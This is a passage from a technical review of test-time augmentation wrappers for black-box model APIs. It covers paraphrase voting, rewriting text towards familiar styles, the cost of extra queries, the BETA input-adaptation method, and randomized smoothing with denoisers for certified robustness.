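Some evidence suggests that weights can still help after such a change. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier that returns a set of possible classes, built to include the right one at a chosen rate. Smaller sets are more useful, and weights learned on clean ImageNet photographs also shrank the sets for four kinds of corrupted photograph.

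However, choosing augmentations carefully worked about as well as learning weights for them. On clean images, with a target of including the right class 99% of the time, the average prediction set had 37.8 classes without augmentation. Learned weights on twelve augmentations cut this to 31.2, and a plain mean using only a crop and a flip cut it to 31.7. On a bird dataset with 2,827 images for fitting and calibration, there was no consistent gain. The weights also differed from those in the earlier study. Blurred copies had consistently high weights in 2020 and zero weight in 2025, so a developer should not copy published weights.

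### Why text is harder

Words can't be changed by small degrees, the way a photograph can be made 1% brighter, so replacing even one word can reverse a text's meaning. *Contextual Augmentation* (Kobayashi, 2018) gives the example of a film review that reads "the actors are fantastic". A language model asked to replace the last word often gives high probability to "bad" or "terrible", since they fit the sentence as well as "good" does. Replacing "the" with "no" also reverses the sentiment. Kobayashi gave the language model the correct label so that it would suggest words to match. This works for training data, where the label is known, but a wrapper is still trying to find the label.

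Replacing words with synonyms can also change the correct answer. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports a check by three people of altered sentence pairs, in a task where the label describes how the two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The original label stayed correct in 82.0% of pairs after synonym substitution, 88.1% after a language model replaced words and 92.9% after paraphrasing, though each figure comes from only about 50 pairs. If each copy keeps its label independently with probability 0.82, the chance that at least one of four copies has a different correct answer is 55%. With the paraphrasing rate of 0.929, it is 26%.

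Some tasks need the original wording. Suppose a user asks for the exact words in a contract that set the notice period. If the wrapper rewords "thirty days' notice in writing" as "a month's written notice", the model can't quote the original from that copy. The wrapper could instead reword only the question. Rewording a text can also change where names occur in it, which is a problem for tasks that mark those positions. *Transplant Then Regenerate* (2025) has a language model produce new position labels for each rewritten text.

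Summarisation may tolerate more change than question answering. *Structure-Preserving Document-Level Data Augmentation via Discourse Parsing* (2026) reports that, in manual checks, the transferred answer was still valid for 96 of 100 altered summarisation examples and 89 of 100 altered question-answering examples.

Lu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation*, tested whether small word changes could help despite this. Their task model, a compact language model, classified online comments as toxic or not with 92.3% accuracy. Each word-level copy had one random word inserted, deleted or replaced, and the wrapper averaged the logits over the copies and the original.

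With one copy, most augmentations caused more corruptions than corrections. With four copies from the same augmentation, all nine word-level methods raised accuracy, by 0.6 to 0.9 points. Lu and colleagues explain the difference by comparing pairs of copies made by synonym replacement. Of the comments that either copy corrected, both corrected about 51%. For corruptions the overlap was only 23%, so they tended to average out.

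This explains why four copies beat one, but not why one copy from each of four different augmentations gave no significant gain with the same number of predictions. Four copies from each of four augmentations raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.0 points but required 17 predictions per comment. The significance tests compared ten random samples that each contained 80% of the same test set, so they understate the uncertainty.

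Changing individual letters consistently failed to help. Lu and colleagues suggest that a changed letter can turn a word's stem into an unrelated one. Their gains from changing whole words may also depend on how little of the text they changed. O'Brien and colleagues gave each word a 30% chance of being changed, up to ten words, and found that insertion and substitution lowered average accuracy on unfamiliar text. Paraphrasing with a language model did better in their tests, though it can also change a text's label.

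### A test on a few hundred labelled inputs

A developer can check most of these assumptions before relying on a wrapper. In a hypothetical example, a shop's task model sorts customer messages into delivery problems, refund requests and safety reports. The developer labels 400 messages, runs each through the model with and without a wrapper that adds four rewordings, and counts how many predictions change in each class.

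| Class | Messages | Right without wrapper | Corrections | Corruptions | Right with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 200 | 160 (80%) | 18 | 6 | 172 (86%) |
| Refund | 140 | 105 (75%) | 12 | 5 | 112 (80%) |
| Safety | 60 | 48 (80%) | 2 | 8 | 42 (70%) |
| All | 400 | 313 (78.25%) | 32 | 19 | 326 (81.5%) |

The wrapper raises overall accuracy by 3.25 points but misses six more safety reports than the model alone, and a shop would probably not accept that trade.

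The developer should also check whether differences like these could be due to chance. Sukumar and Thayasiyam use McNemar's test, which considers only the inputs that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. If corrections and corruptions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 19 would occur about 9% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time, so neither result is conclusive. Labelling three times as many safety messages would help. If the ratio held, the split would be 24 to 6, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 700 tries.

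To find the cause, people need to read the copies. Automatic checks help, but *Human-in-the-Loop Synthetic Text Data Inspection with Provenance Tracking* (Kang, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2024) found that no single technique removed the need for human inspection. A panel of other models, for instance, makes its own mistakes. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), such a panel confirmed the answers to 88.2% of rephrased problems, and much of the remaining 11.8% seemed to be due to the panel's mistakes rather than the rewording.

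The readers should label the copies without seeing the original label. *Can vectors read minds better than experts?* (2021) compared ways of altering children's written answers, and its experts received the examples from all methods in random order. Mixing in some unaltered messages also helps, since people disagree about those too.

Suppose the readers agree with the original label on 97 of 100 delivery copies, 95 of 100 refund copies and 81 of 100 safety copies, and on nearly all the unaltered messages. Agreement is lower on the safety copies because the rewording has turned "I got a shock from the handle" into "I was shocked by the handle", which sounds like a complaint about quality. If the readers had agreed with the original labels on the safety copies too, and the model had still done worse on them than on the unaltered messages, the developer would instead suspect that the model couldn't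 classify the new wording.

The last measurement, how often the copies' answers disagree, needs no labels. Here the copies might disagree on 21% of delivery messages, 23% of refund requests and 35% of safety reports. A figure near zero would mean the extra queries were wasted. The high figure for safety reports would look like useful diversity if the developer had not also checked the labels.

One fix is to keep the model's original answer whenever that answer is "safety". This prevents all eight corruptions in that class and keeps both corrections, because the model had first put those two messages in another class. But it also blocks any correction of a delivery or refund message that the model first mistook for a safety report. Since the developer chose this rule after seeing these 400 messages, it needs testing on new ones.

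## Gains on unfamiliar text and images, and their cost in queries

The largest measured gains on text come from older, fairly small models classifying writing unlike their training data. Stronger models gain a point or two on ordinary tests, and there is little evidence about how they do on unfamiliar text. Each augmented copy of an input also requires another API call, and for text, making the copies can cost more than the calls.

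### Rewriting reviews, comments and news

O'Brien and colleagues tested three tasks, each with one familiar dataset and one or more unfamiliar ones. For sentiment, the familiar data were Amazon reviews, and the unfamiliar data came from three collections, including film reviews. For toxicity, the familiar data were Civil Comments, a collection of comments on news articles, and the unfamiliar data came from three other collections. For news topics, the unfamiliar data were news articles that GPT-3.5 had rewritten as social media posts, which changed the style but kept the topics.

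The researchers used three task models. They trained two older language models, BERT and T5-Large, separately on the familiar data for each task. The third, Falcon-7B, is a general language model that received sixteen labelled examples in its prompt. All three ran locally with frozen weights, so the researchers only simulated API access.

Another language model, Stable Beluga 2, wrote four new versions of each input, using one of two prompts. The first prompt asked for a plain paraphrase. The second gave sixteen examples from the familiar data and asked the model to rewrite the input as if it were one of them, changing details if necessary. The wrapper combined the outputs for the original and the new versions by averaging probabilities for BERT and taking a vote for the other two models. The table gives accuracy on the unfamiliar data, in per cent, averaged over four runs.

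| Task model | Copies | Sentiment | Toxicity | News | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 52.05 | 53.88 | 88.57 | |
| BERT | paraphrased | 55.24 | 64.67 | 88.97 | +4.79 |
| BERT | rewritten to match examples | 57.17 | 61.06 | 89.72 | +4.48 |
| T5 | none | 58.09 | 58.83 | 88.99 | |
| T5 | paraphrased | 59.01 | 67.20 | 89.98 | +3.43 |
| T5 | rewritten to match examples | 59.75 | 63.83 | 90.30 | +2.66 |
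| Falcon-7B | none | 46.77 | 59.11 | 25.86 | |
| Falcon-7B | paraphrased | 45.15 | 58.90 | 27.50 | −0.06 |
| Falcon-7B | rewritten to match examples | 43.79 | 58.11 | 27.82 | −0.67 |

Averaged over the three tasks, plain paraphrasing did slightly better than rewriting towards examples for every model, and it needs no examples from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues call rewriting towards examples the best method overall, and it did best on sentiment and news for BERT and T5.

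The rewriting also did little to make the film reviews resemble the Amazon reviews, which was its purpose. The researchers turned the texts into lists of numbers that represent their content and style, then measured how similar the two sets of reviews were. The similarity was 0.33 before rewriting and 0.34 after, out of a maximum of 1. The copies therefore apparently helped for some other reason.

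Simpler augmentations did worse. Inserting words lowered BERT's average accuracy by 0.29 points, and substituting words lowered it by 0.53. Translating the text into German and back raised it by 2.85 points, but nearly all of that gain came from the toxicity task.

A wrapper also processes familiar inputs, which may be most of a developer's traffic. Rewriting raised BERT's accuracy on familiar comments from 88.46% to 91.45% but lowered T5's accuracy on ordinary news articles from 94.87% to 91.99%.

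Falcon's results are weak evidence for the warning about larger models that O'Brien and colleagues draw from them. The news test has four classes of equal size, so Falcon's 25.86% is about what guessing would give, and a vote cannot help a model that is not doing the task. The researchers also tried three sizes of another model, Pythia, with between 2.8 and 12 billion parameters, and found no clear link between size and gain, but Pythia was guessing on the news test too.

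### One collection accounts for the toxicity gain

BERT gained most on toxicity, and nearly all of that gain came from one of the three collections. The gain can be broken down this way because Song and colleagues later published the same trained BERT's accuracy on each collection.

| Collection | Comments | BERT alone (%) | With paraphrases (%) | With rewriting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCivil | 824 | 30.5 | 63.0 | 51.8 |
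| ToxiGen | 944 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Implicit Hate | 21,480 | 64.5 | 65.0 | 65.7 |

AdvCivil is an adversarial version of Civil Comments, and BERT alone does worse on it than random guessing. Gains on AdvCivil are better evidence that augmentation undoes deliberate changes than that it helps with an unfamiliar style. Without AdvCivil, BERT's average gain over the three tasks drops from 4.5 points to 2.1 for rewriting, and from 4.8 to 1.2 for paraphrasing.

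BERT still performs poorly on AdvCivil despite the large gains. About 82% of the dataset's comments are toxic, so a program that called every comment toxic would be more accurate than BERT with either kind of copy.

O'Brien and colleagues also broke down the changed answers by class. With rewriting, only non-toxic comments had a net gain in correct answers, which is of little use to a moderator trying to catch abuse. However, that count pools all the comments, and 92% of them are from Implicit Hate. In AdvCivil, correct answers rose by about 176, but only 152 of its comments are non-toxic, so toxic comments must have had a net gain there too. In the sentiment task, accuracy rose on positive and neutral texts and fell slightly on negative ones.

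The researchers also had the rewriting model classify the texts itself. On unfamiliar toxicity data it scored 71.76%, compared with 61.06% for BERT with rewritten copies, so a developer with that traffic would do better to drop BERT and use the rewriting model as the classifier. On familiar comments, the rewriting model scored only 76.32%, compared with 91.45% for BERT with copies. The rewriting model was also worse on unfamiliar sentiment and news data.

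### Changing only the style

If a prompt lets the rewriter change details, the rewriter may also change the text's correct label. Song and colleagues therefore separate a text's background features, such as tone and sentence structure, from the features that determine its label. They prompt the rewriter to change only the background features, and add a short clause for each task listing what must stay. For sentiment, the rewriter must preserve whether the text is positive or negative, how strongly, and about what. For toxicity, it must keep every insult word for word.

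The rest of the design follows O'Brien's, with sixteen examples in the prompt and four copies plus the original. The task models were T5, BERT and a version of Llama-2 trained for each task. With Stable Beluga 2 as the rewriter, accuracy in per cent was as follows.

| Task model | Data | No copies | Free rewriting | Style only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | AdvCivil | 47.0 | 60.1 | 74.8 |
| T5 | average of the other six | 65.4 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
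| BERT | AdvCivil | 30.5 | 52.8 | 67.2 |
| BERT | average of the other six | 62.7 | 64.6 | 64.9 |
| Llama-2 | AdvCivil | 29.7 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| Llama-2 | average of the other six | 62.7 | 61.6 | 63.8 |

Most of the gain again comes from AdvCivil. On the other six collections, restricting the rewrite to style gains 0.2 points over free rewriting for T5 and BERT, and 2.2 for Llama-2. The comparison also omits plain paraphrases. O'Brien's paraphrases, written by the same model, had already brought BERT to 63.0% and T5 to 70.7% on AdvCivil. Compared with those, the new prompt gains about 4 points on AdvCivil rather than 14.

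The case for restricting rewrites to style is stronger with a better rewriter. When GPT-4o rewrote freely, BERT's average over all seven collections rose only from 57.9% to 58.1%, but with the style-only prompt it reached 69.4%. Roughly half of that gain remains without AdvCivil. The comparison does not include how well GPT-4o classifies the texts itself, which a developer paying for it would also want to know.

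The method works poorly on short texts whose meaning depends on exact wording. ToxiGen and Implicit Hate contain many brief, indirect insults with little style to change. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the rewriter, average accuracy fell from 66.0% to 63.0% on ToxiGen and from 65.4% to 63.4% on Implicit Hate. Song and colleagues read through the failures and found three kinds: copies that stayed too close to the original style, copies whose meaning had changed, and copies that added invented details or left out the key one.

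Developers with few examples of familiar data can still use the method. On AdvCivil, six examples in the prompt raised T5 to 75.0%, and ten raised it to 76.7%, the best result.

With either kind of rewriting, accuracy remains lower on unfamiliar text than on familiar text. BERT classifies about 90% of Amazon reviews correctly, but on unfamiliar sentiment data it gets 52% without rewritten copies and 56% with style-only copies.

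### Voting with stronger language models

Kozodoi and colleagues ran the closest test of a recent commercial model, giving Claude 4.5 Haiku 400 questions from each of six benchmarks. Paraphrase voting gained 1.8 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 2.7). It also beat voting on repeats of the unaltered question on five of the six benchmarks, so some of the gain seems to come from the rewording.

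These are standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics and film-review sentiment. They were not chosen to differ from the model's training data, so the result is only weak evidence of how the method performs on unfamiliar inputs. The paper limits its conclusion to mid-tier models like Haiku and recommends the method mainly where a single call is right 40% to 80% of the time.

Researchers also disagree about how much wording affects language models. Kozodoi and colleagues cite Hua and colleagues, who argue that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from rigid answer matching, where the scoring program marks a right answer wrong because of its form. Kozodoi and colleagues reply that they scored every method with the same program. That makes the comparison fair, but a vote could still gain partly by outvoting right answers that the program marked wrong.

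Two other studies from 2026 vary the instructions rather than the input, so their method is related to test-time augmentation but distinct from it. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) had two open models, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, check proofs. Combining twelve different prompts worked better than repeating the best single prompt twelve times, even though the researchers chose the most favourable voting threshold for the repeats afterwards. Merging all twelve prompts into one long prompt did about as well as the basic prompt. The paper attributes the repeats' instability to correlation, because all twelve answers on a doubtful proof are close to the same borderline.

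*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) took votes over four prompts. For GPT-5.2, all four together beat every combination of three. For the Llama 3.1 models, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek, at least one combination of three did better than all four, so adding a prompt can make the vote worse.

Customers of current models have little of the evidence that matters most to them. The experiments on unfamiliar text use small or older task models, and those on stronger models use ordinary benchmarks. Because a current model's training data are secret and include much of the web, it is hard to say what would count as unfamiliar to it, and a customer doesn't know which style to rewrite towards. Plain paraphrasing carries over most easily, and the best available estimate of its benefit is Haiku's gain of one or two points.

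### Damaged photographs and questions about pictures

For images, Zhang and colleagues tested plain augmentation on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with fifteen kinds of artificial damage such as noise, blur and fog. The task model was ViT-B/16, an image classifier with 87 million parameters. Averaging its predictions over 64 views of each photograph raised accuracy from 55.5% to 55.6%.

That average includes large effects in both directions. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.6% on low-contrast photographs, and from 35.6% to 48.6% on photographs blurred as if by frosted glass. It fell on ten of the fifteen kinds of damage, including fog, from 65.7% to 60.0%. A developer who knows that a camera produces low-contrast pictures could therefore gain a lot from the wrapper, but the same wrapper reduces accuracy for a camera that looks out on fog.

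A more selective method, ZERO, did better with CLIP, which matches images to descriptions. Using 64 views, it raised average accuracy over five ImageNet collections from 59.1% to 63.7%. But accuracy on satellite pictures fell from 42.0% to 39.6%. The method also needs logits, which most APIs don't return.

For models that answer questions about pictures, the results relevant to API use come from voting on final answers. Kaya and colleagues tested this on the small model SmolVLM2, using eight altered versions of each question and picture. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 72.7% on yes-or-no questions and from 27.8% to 30.8% on a hard multiple-choice test, but fell by 0.2 and 0.9 points on two tests of reading text in images. Together with the gains that Bai and colleagues measured on LLaVA, these results suggest that voting can help small open models on some kinds of question, but they don't show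 how much large commercial models would gain.

### The price of a copy

If a call costs *c*, the wrapper uses *m* versions of the input including the original, and making the copies costs *r*, then each answer costs

m·c + r

For images, *r* is close to zero because a crop or a flip takes almost no computing. Clarifai, the image-recognition company, charged 0.32 cents per request when Zhang and colleagues tested its API in 2026. At that price, 100,000 images cost 320 dollars with one call each, 1,600 dollars with four added copies, and 20,480 dollars with 64 views. If the 64 views gained only 0.1 points, as ViT-B/16 did on ImageNet-C, they would correct about 100 more images, at roughly 200 dollars each.

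For text, *r* can exceed everything else. Language model APIs charge by the token, and usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Suppose a read token costs one unit and a written token costs five, and that a review has 200 tokens, the instructions have 100, and the answer has 5. One classification then costs 300 + 25 = 325 units, and five cost 1,625. Writing four paraphrases in one call costs 300 units for reading and 4,000 for writing. If the same model does both jobs, the total is 5,925 units, about 18 times the price of a single classification. Adding sixteen example reviews to the rewriting prompt raises this to 28 times.

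The ratio changes when the answers are long. If the model reasons for 1,000 tokens before it answers, a single call costs 5,325 and the whole wrapper costs 30,925, about six times as much. A cheaper rewriter lowers the total cost in both cases, though it may write worse copies.

Writing the copies also takes time. Song and colleagues found that an eight-billion-parameter rewriter on local hardware took 2.6 seconds on average to write four style-only versions of a film review, and that a similar model took 5.6 seconds for an AdvCivil comment. The task model can't start on the copies until they are written, but the calls to it can then run in parallel if the API's rate limits allow.

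The simplest way to reduce the cost is to make fewer copies. In the tests by O'Brien and colleagues, the gain from paraphrasing and rewriting mostly levelled off after two copies, while word-level changes sometimes benefited from more. Kozodoi and colleagues likewise found that paraphrases reached their best accuracy with fewer samples than other methods. In the short-answer example, using two paraphrases instead of four reduces the cost from 18 times that of a single answer to 10 times.

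### Copies only for uncertain answers

Another saving is to skip the copies when the model is already confident. O'Brien and colleagues measure confidence by the entropy of the probabilities that the model gives the original input:

H = −Σ p·log₂ p

Entropy (H) is zero when one class has all the probability. With two classes, it reaches its maximum of 1 when both are equally likely. If H is at or above a chosen threshold, the wrapper makes the copies. Otherwise it returns the original answer.

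In the first kettle example, the model gave "negative" a probability of 0.40, so the entropy was 0.97. This is above a threshold of 0.8, so the wrapper would make the copies and correct the answer. In the second version, the probability was 0.10 and the entropy 0.47, so the wrapper would accept the wrong answer without checking. The rule saves money by making no copies when the model is confident. This leaves confident mistakes uncorrected, but copies are less likely to correct those anyway.

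With BERT and rewriting towards examples, the rule reduced the number of inputs that needed copies by 57.74% on average.

| Task | Inputs that got copies | Gain with copies for all | Gain with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 56.5% | 5.12 points | 4.33 points |
| Toxicity | 66.5% | 7.18 points | 4.45 points |
| News | 3.8% | 1.15 points | about half |

The news task raises the average saving because BERT was rarely uncertain there. On the other two tasks, the savings were 43% and 34%. If 56.5% of the short reviews in the cost example needed four paraphrases, the average answer would still cost about 11 times as much as a single call.

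The rule needs probabilities, which many current language models don't return, and a labelled set of familiar inputs, which a customer may not have. O'Brien and colleagues used such a set to pick a threshold that balanced accuracy against the number of copies. They needed no labels for the unfamiliar data, but the same threshold may not suit it.

A wrapper that gets only labels can instead save calls by ending the vote early. In a plain vote among five, three matching answers settle the result, so the wrapper can send the original and two paraphrases first, and make the other two only if the first three answers differ. This never changes the outcome of the vote, but it adds a delay when the answers differ. It would often save calls, since Kozodoi and colleagues found that Claude gave the same answer to all the paraphrased copies for about 73% of questions.

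### One call per image

The adaptation method from Zhang and colleagues, which they call BETA, avoids extra calls altogether. The pattern that it adds to every image is a frame 16 pixels wide. It learns this pattern from the incoming images, batch by batch, with the help of the small classifier on the caller's computer:

1. It adds the current pattern to each image in the batch.
2. It sends each image to the API once and also runs it through the local classifier.
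3. It mixes the two sets of probabilities, with a weight of 0.4 for the local model and 0.6 for the API.
4. It adjusts the pattern slightly so that the mixed prediction becomes more confident, using gradients from the local model alone.

The API supplies no gradient, but the method uses its probabilities to steer the pattern towards classes that are plausible under both models. To keep the pattern from destroying the image, the method ignores images on which the local model is very uncertain and penalises patterns that change the local model's predictions too much. Without either safeguard, accuracy on ImageNet-C dropped to 51.6%, below the task model's 55.5% without the method.

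Using both raised accuracy to 62.6% with the same number of API calls as ordinary use. The local classifier alone scored only 39.5%, so BETA's accuracy did not come simply from copying its answers. On Clarifai's commercial API, with a budget of five dollars for each kind of damage, average accuracy rose from 44.3% to 54.7%.

Unlike a plain wrapper, BETA needs a probability for every class and a local model that covers the same classes. The published version handles only classification. BETA also learns from the stream of images, so the answer for one image depends partly on earlier ones. It does worse with small batches, though it still reached 59.3% with four images at a time. If the API gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the pattern can drift towards the wrong class. Zhang and colleagues don't expect any method that makes a single query and changes only the input to recover from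 that.

### Paying for a better model instead

The money spent on extra copies could instead pay for a stronger task model, which performs better with a single call in several of these experiments.

| Test | Weaker model with a wrapper | Stronger model, one call |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged photographs (ImageNet-C) | ViT-B/16, 64 views: 55.6% | ViT-L/16: 61.1% |
| Skin lesions | CLIP, augmented views: 57.1% | BiomedCLIP: 60.9% |
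| Multilingual questions | Claude 4.5 Haiku, paraphrase vote: 82.5% | Claude 4.5 Opus: 88.25% |

The first two rows come from Zhang and colleagues and the third from Kozodoi and colleagues. In the first comparison, BETA raises ViT-B/16 to 62.6%, which puts it slightly above the larger model. In the second, it brings CLIP to 58.6%, still below a model trained on biomedical images.

A better model isn't always available. A hospital may have approval for only one scan-reading product, and a company's other software may depend on one supplier's labels. Some developers will already be using the best model they can buy, so what matters to them is how much augmented copies improve a strong model. For ViT-L/16, 64 copies added 0.8 points.

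When a developer can choose between a stronger model and a test-time augmentation wrapper, the choice depends largely on price. A stronger model that costs three times as much per call is cheaper than a wrapper that makes five calls to the original model. For short texts, where paraphrasing can multiply the bill by 18, even a model at ten times the price would cost less. A developer can test both options on the same few hundred labelled inputs and divide the extra cost of each by the number of extra correct answers.

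## Random noise and voting with a proof

The gains in the previous section are averages over many inputs, so they don't guarantee any single answer. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an input, lets a developer prove that small changes to that input won't alter the answer. The wrapper needs only labels from the task model. Verifiers, which prove similar guarantees by analysing a network directly, need its structure and weights, as *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) explains.

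### From votes to a certified radius

Lecuyer and colleagues first used noise and voting to prove robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then derived the formula that later work relies on. For a photograph whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the wrapper does the following:

1. It makes a noisy copy by adding a separate random number to every pixel value. The numbers come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*.
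2. It sends a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, to the task model and notes the commonest label, A.
3. It sends *n* fresh noisy copies, usually many more than 100, and counts how many get label A.
4. From this count it calculates a lower bound on p_A, the probability that the model gives label A to a noisy copy. The bound has at most a small probability α, usually 0.001, of being too high.
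5. If the bound is above one half, the wrapper returns A with a certified radius. Otherwise it abstains.

The count in step 3 needs fresh copies because a label that won the first batch may have won partly by luck. The certified radius is

R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.977 becomes about 2. In practice the wrapper sets p_B to 1 − p_A, as if every other vote went to the runner-up, which simplifies the formula to R = s·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

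The radius R is a distance between images, calculated by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root. The smoothed answer is the label that the model would give most often over all possible noise. Under the theorem, any change to the image smaller than R leaves the smoothed answer the same.

The proof compares noisy copies of the original image, which form a cloud around it, with noisy copies of the attacked image, which form an identical cloud shifted by the attacker's change. If the length of that change is small compared with *s*, the clouds overlap heavily, so a label that is common in one cannot be rare in the other.

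To find out how rare it could become, Cohen and colleagues look for the least favourable model that fits the votes. This model gives label A to a share p_A of the original cloud, but it puts the boundary where the shift does the most damage, on a flat plane at right angles to the attacker's change. The plane lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the centre of the original cloud. A change of length *d* moves the centre d/s standard deviations towards it, so the probability of label A falls to

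Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/s)

This stays above one half as long as *d* is less than s·Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius. The real task model can't do worse than the least favourable one, so the customer doesn't need to know anything about its architecture. No one can prove a larger radius from these two probabilities alone, because the real model might be the least favourable one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still uses the same bound, which depends only on the vote probability, the noise and the size of the change.

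### What 100 or 10,000 votes can certify

Suppose the noise *s* is 0.25, the error probability α is 0.001, and all *n* noisy copies get the same label. The lower bound on p_A is then α^(1/n), because a model with a lower p_A would produce *n* matching votes less than once in a thousand tries. With 100 copies, the bound is 0.001^(1/100) = 0.933, and Φ⁻¹(0.933) is 1.50, so the radius is 0.25 × 1.50 = 0.375.

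| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.375 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

Even nine matching votes are too few to certify a prediction at this error probability, so the four or five copies that suffice for an ordinary wrapper are not enough here. Going from 10,000 copies to 100,000 adds only 0.15 to the certified radius.

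The radius shrinks quickly when the copies get different labels. If 90 of 100 copies get label A, the radius is about 0.19. If 9,000 of 10,000 do, it is 0.31, and more queries cannot raise it above 0.32 as long as one copy in ten gets another label. If only 65 of 100 copies get label A, the wrapper has to abstain.

These distances are small in terms of pixels. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels in one pixel, 25 levels in each of 100 pixels, or 8 levels in each of 1,000. A radius of 0.375 allows about 96 levels in one pixel, or about 10 in each of 100.

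Many attacks alter the whole picture slightly. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a change of length 0.80 spread evenly over them alters each by about half a brightness level. Changing every value by four levels, which few people would notice, gives a length of about 6. An attacker who may change every pixel a little, as in the definition by Ilyas and colleagues, can therefore easily exceed the certified radius.

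The developer can raise the radius by adding more noise, since R is proportional to *s*, but the noise also obscures the picture. Researchers measure this trade-off by certified accuracy, the share of test images that get the right answer with at least a given radius. Cohen and colleagues trained networks on noisy ImageNet photographs. At noise of 0.25, the vote was right on 67% of images, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%. At noise of 1.0, the best level for a radius of 3.0, the vote was right on 44% of images, and certified accuracy at that radius was 12%.

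Clarifai charged 0.32 cents per request in 2026, so classifying one photograph would cost 32 cents with 100 noisy copies and 32 dollars with 10,000. In a cheaper procedure that gives an answer without a radius, the wrapper sends about 100 copies and returns the most common label if chance is unlikely to explain its lead over the runner-up. Otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a label other than the smoothed answer is at most α. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet test at noise of 0.25, this vote abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

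A developer can run the count, which takes many queries, on a labelled sample in advance to estimate how many images are safe at a given radius, then run the vote, which takes fewer, on live traffic. Even within the certified radius, an attacker may be able to bring the vote so close to a tie that the wrapper repeatedly abstains. This is a nuisance for a shop, but a more serious problem for a vehicle that has to act on a road sign.

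### Cleaning the noise off first

The theorem holds for any model, but it is only useful if the model still recognises noisy images, and most models don't. Cohen and colleagues explain that images have so many pixels that noisy photographs hardly overlap with natural ones, so a model trained only on clean pictures has had no chance to learn them. They addressed this by training on noisy images, which an API customer cannot do.

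*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) places a second network, a denoiser, in front of the task model. The wrapper adds Gaussian noise to the image, the denoiser removes as much of it as it can, and the task model labels the result. The proof treats the denoiser and the task model as one model, so the same formula applies. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise, which is much easier than finding or removing the attacker's change.

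Salman and colleagues got better results when they trained the denoiser not just to restore the image but also to preserve the label that a classifier gives to the clean version. This training needs the classifier's gradients, so for a task model behind an API they used freely available classifiers as stand-ins. The denoised images had odd artefacts, but the task model recognised them better.

The tests used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, both as a black box and with access to its gradients. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

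| Radius | No denoiser | Denoiser, black-box | Denoiser, gradients available | Model trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32 | 48 | 50 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 31 | 33 | 52 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 39 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 29 |

At radius 0.5, the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 4% to 31% with black-box access. Access to the gradients would have added only two points, so the customer loses little by training the denoiser on stand-in models. Being unable to retrain the task model lowers certified accuracy much more, by about 20 points at that radius.

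The wrapper also lowers accuracy on unattacked images. In the setting that gave 31%, the vote was right on 56% of them, while Shanmugam and colleagues measured about 76% for a ResNet-50 on its own. A developer would lose correct answers on about a fifth of all photographs to protect about a third of them against attacks that may never happen.

### A test on four commercial services

Salman and colleagues then applied the method to image services from Microsoft (Azure), Google, Amazon (AWS) and Clarifai, whose models were secret. They took 100 random ImageNet photographs, made 100 copies of each with noise of 0.25, cleaned the copies with a denoiser and sent them to each service. The service returned a ranked list of labels for each copy, and they counted only the top label as that copy's vote.

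On all four services, both kinds of denoiser gave higher certified accuracy than sending the noisy copies directly. The denoisers trained to preserve labels generally did better, although they were trained using stand-in classifiers unconnected to the commercial models. As far as the researchers knew, this was the first provable defence of a public API. An ordinary customer could use it, given enough computing power for the denoiser. Training one took about two days on four graphics processors, and the researchers published theirs.

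The test used only 100 photographs, which is too few to measure accuracy closely. With 100 votes per photograph at this noise level, no certificate can exceed a radius of 0.375. Salman and colleagues kept to 100 copies of each photograph because of the cost. When they sent 1,000 copies of each to Azure, certified accuracy rose, as expected, because the highest possible radius goes up to 0.62.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

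Two years later, better denoisers were publicly available. Diffusion models, which generate pictures, are trained to remove Gaussian noise from images, as the wrapper's denoiser must. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier without training either. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 71.1%, and the vote was right on 82.8% of unattacked images.

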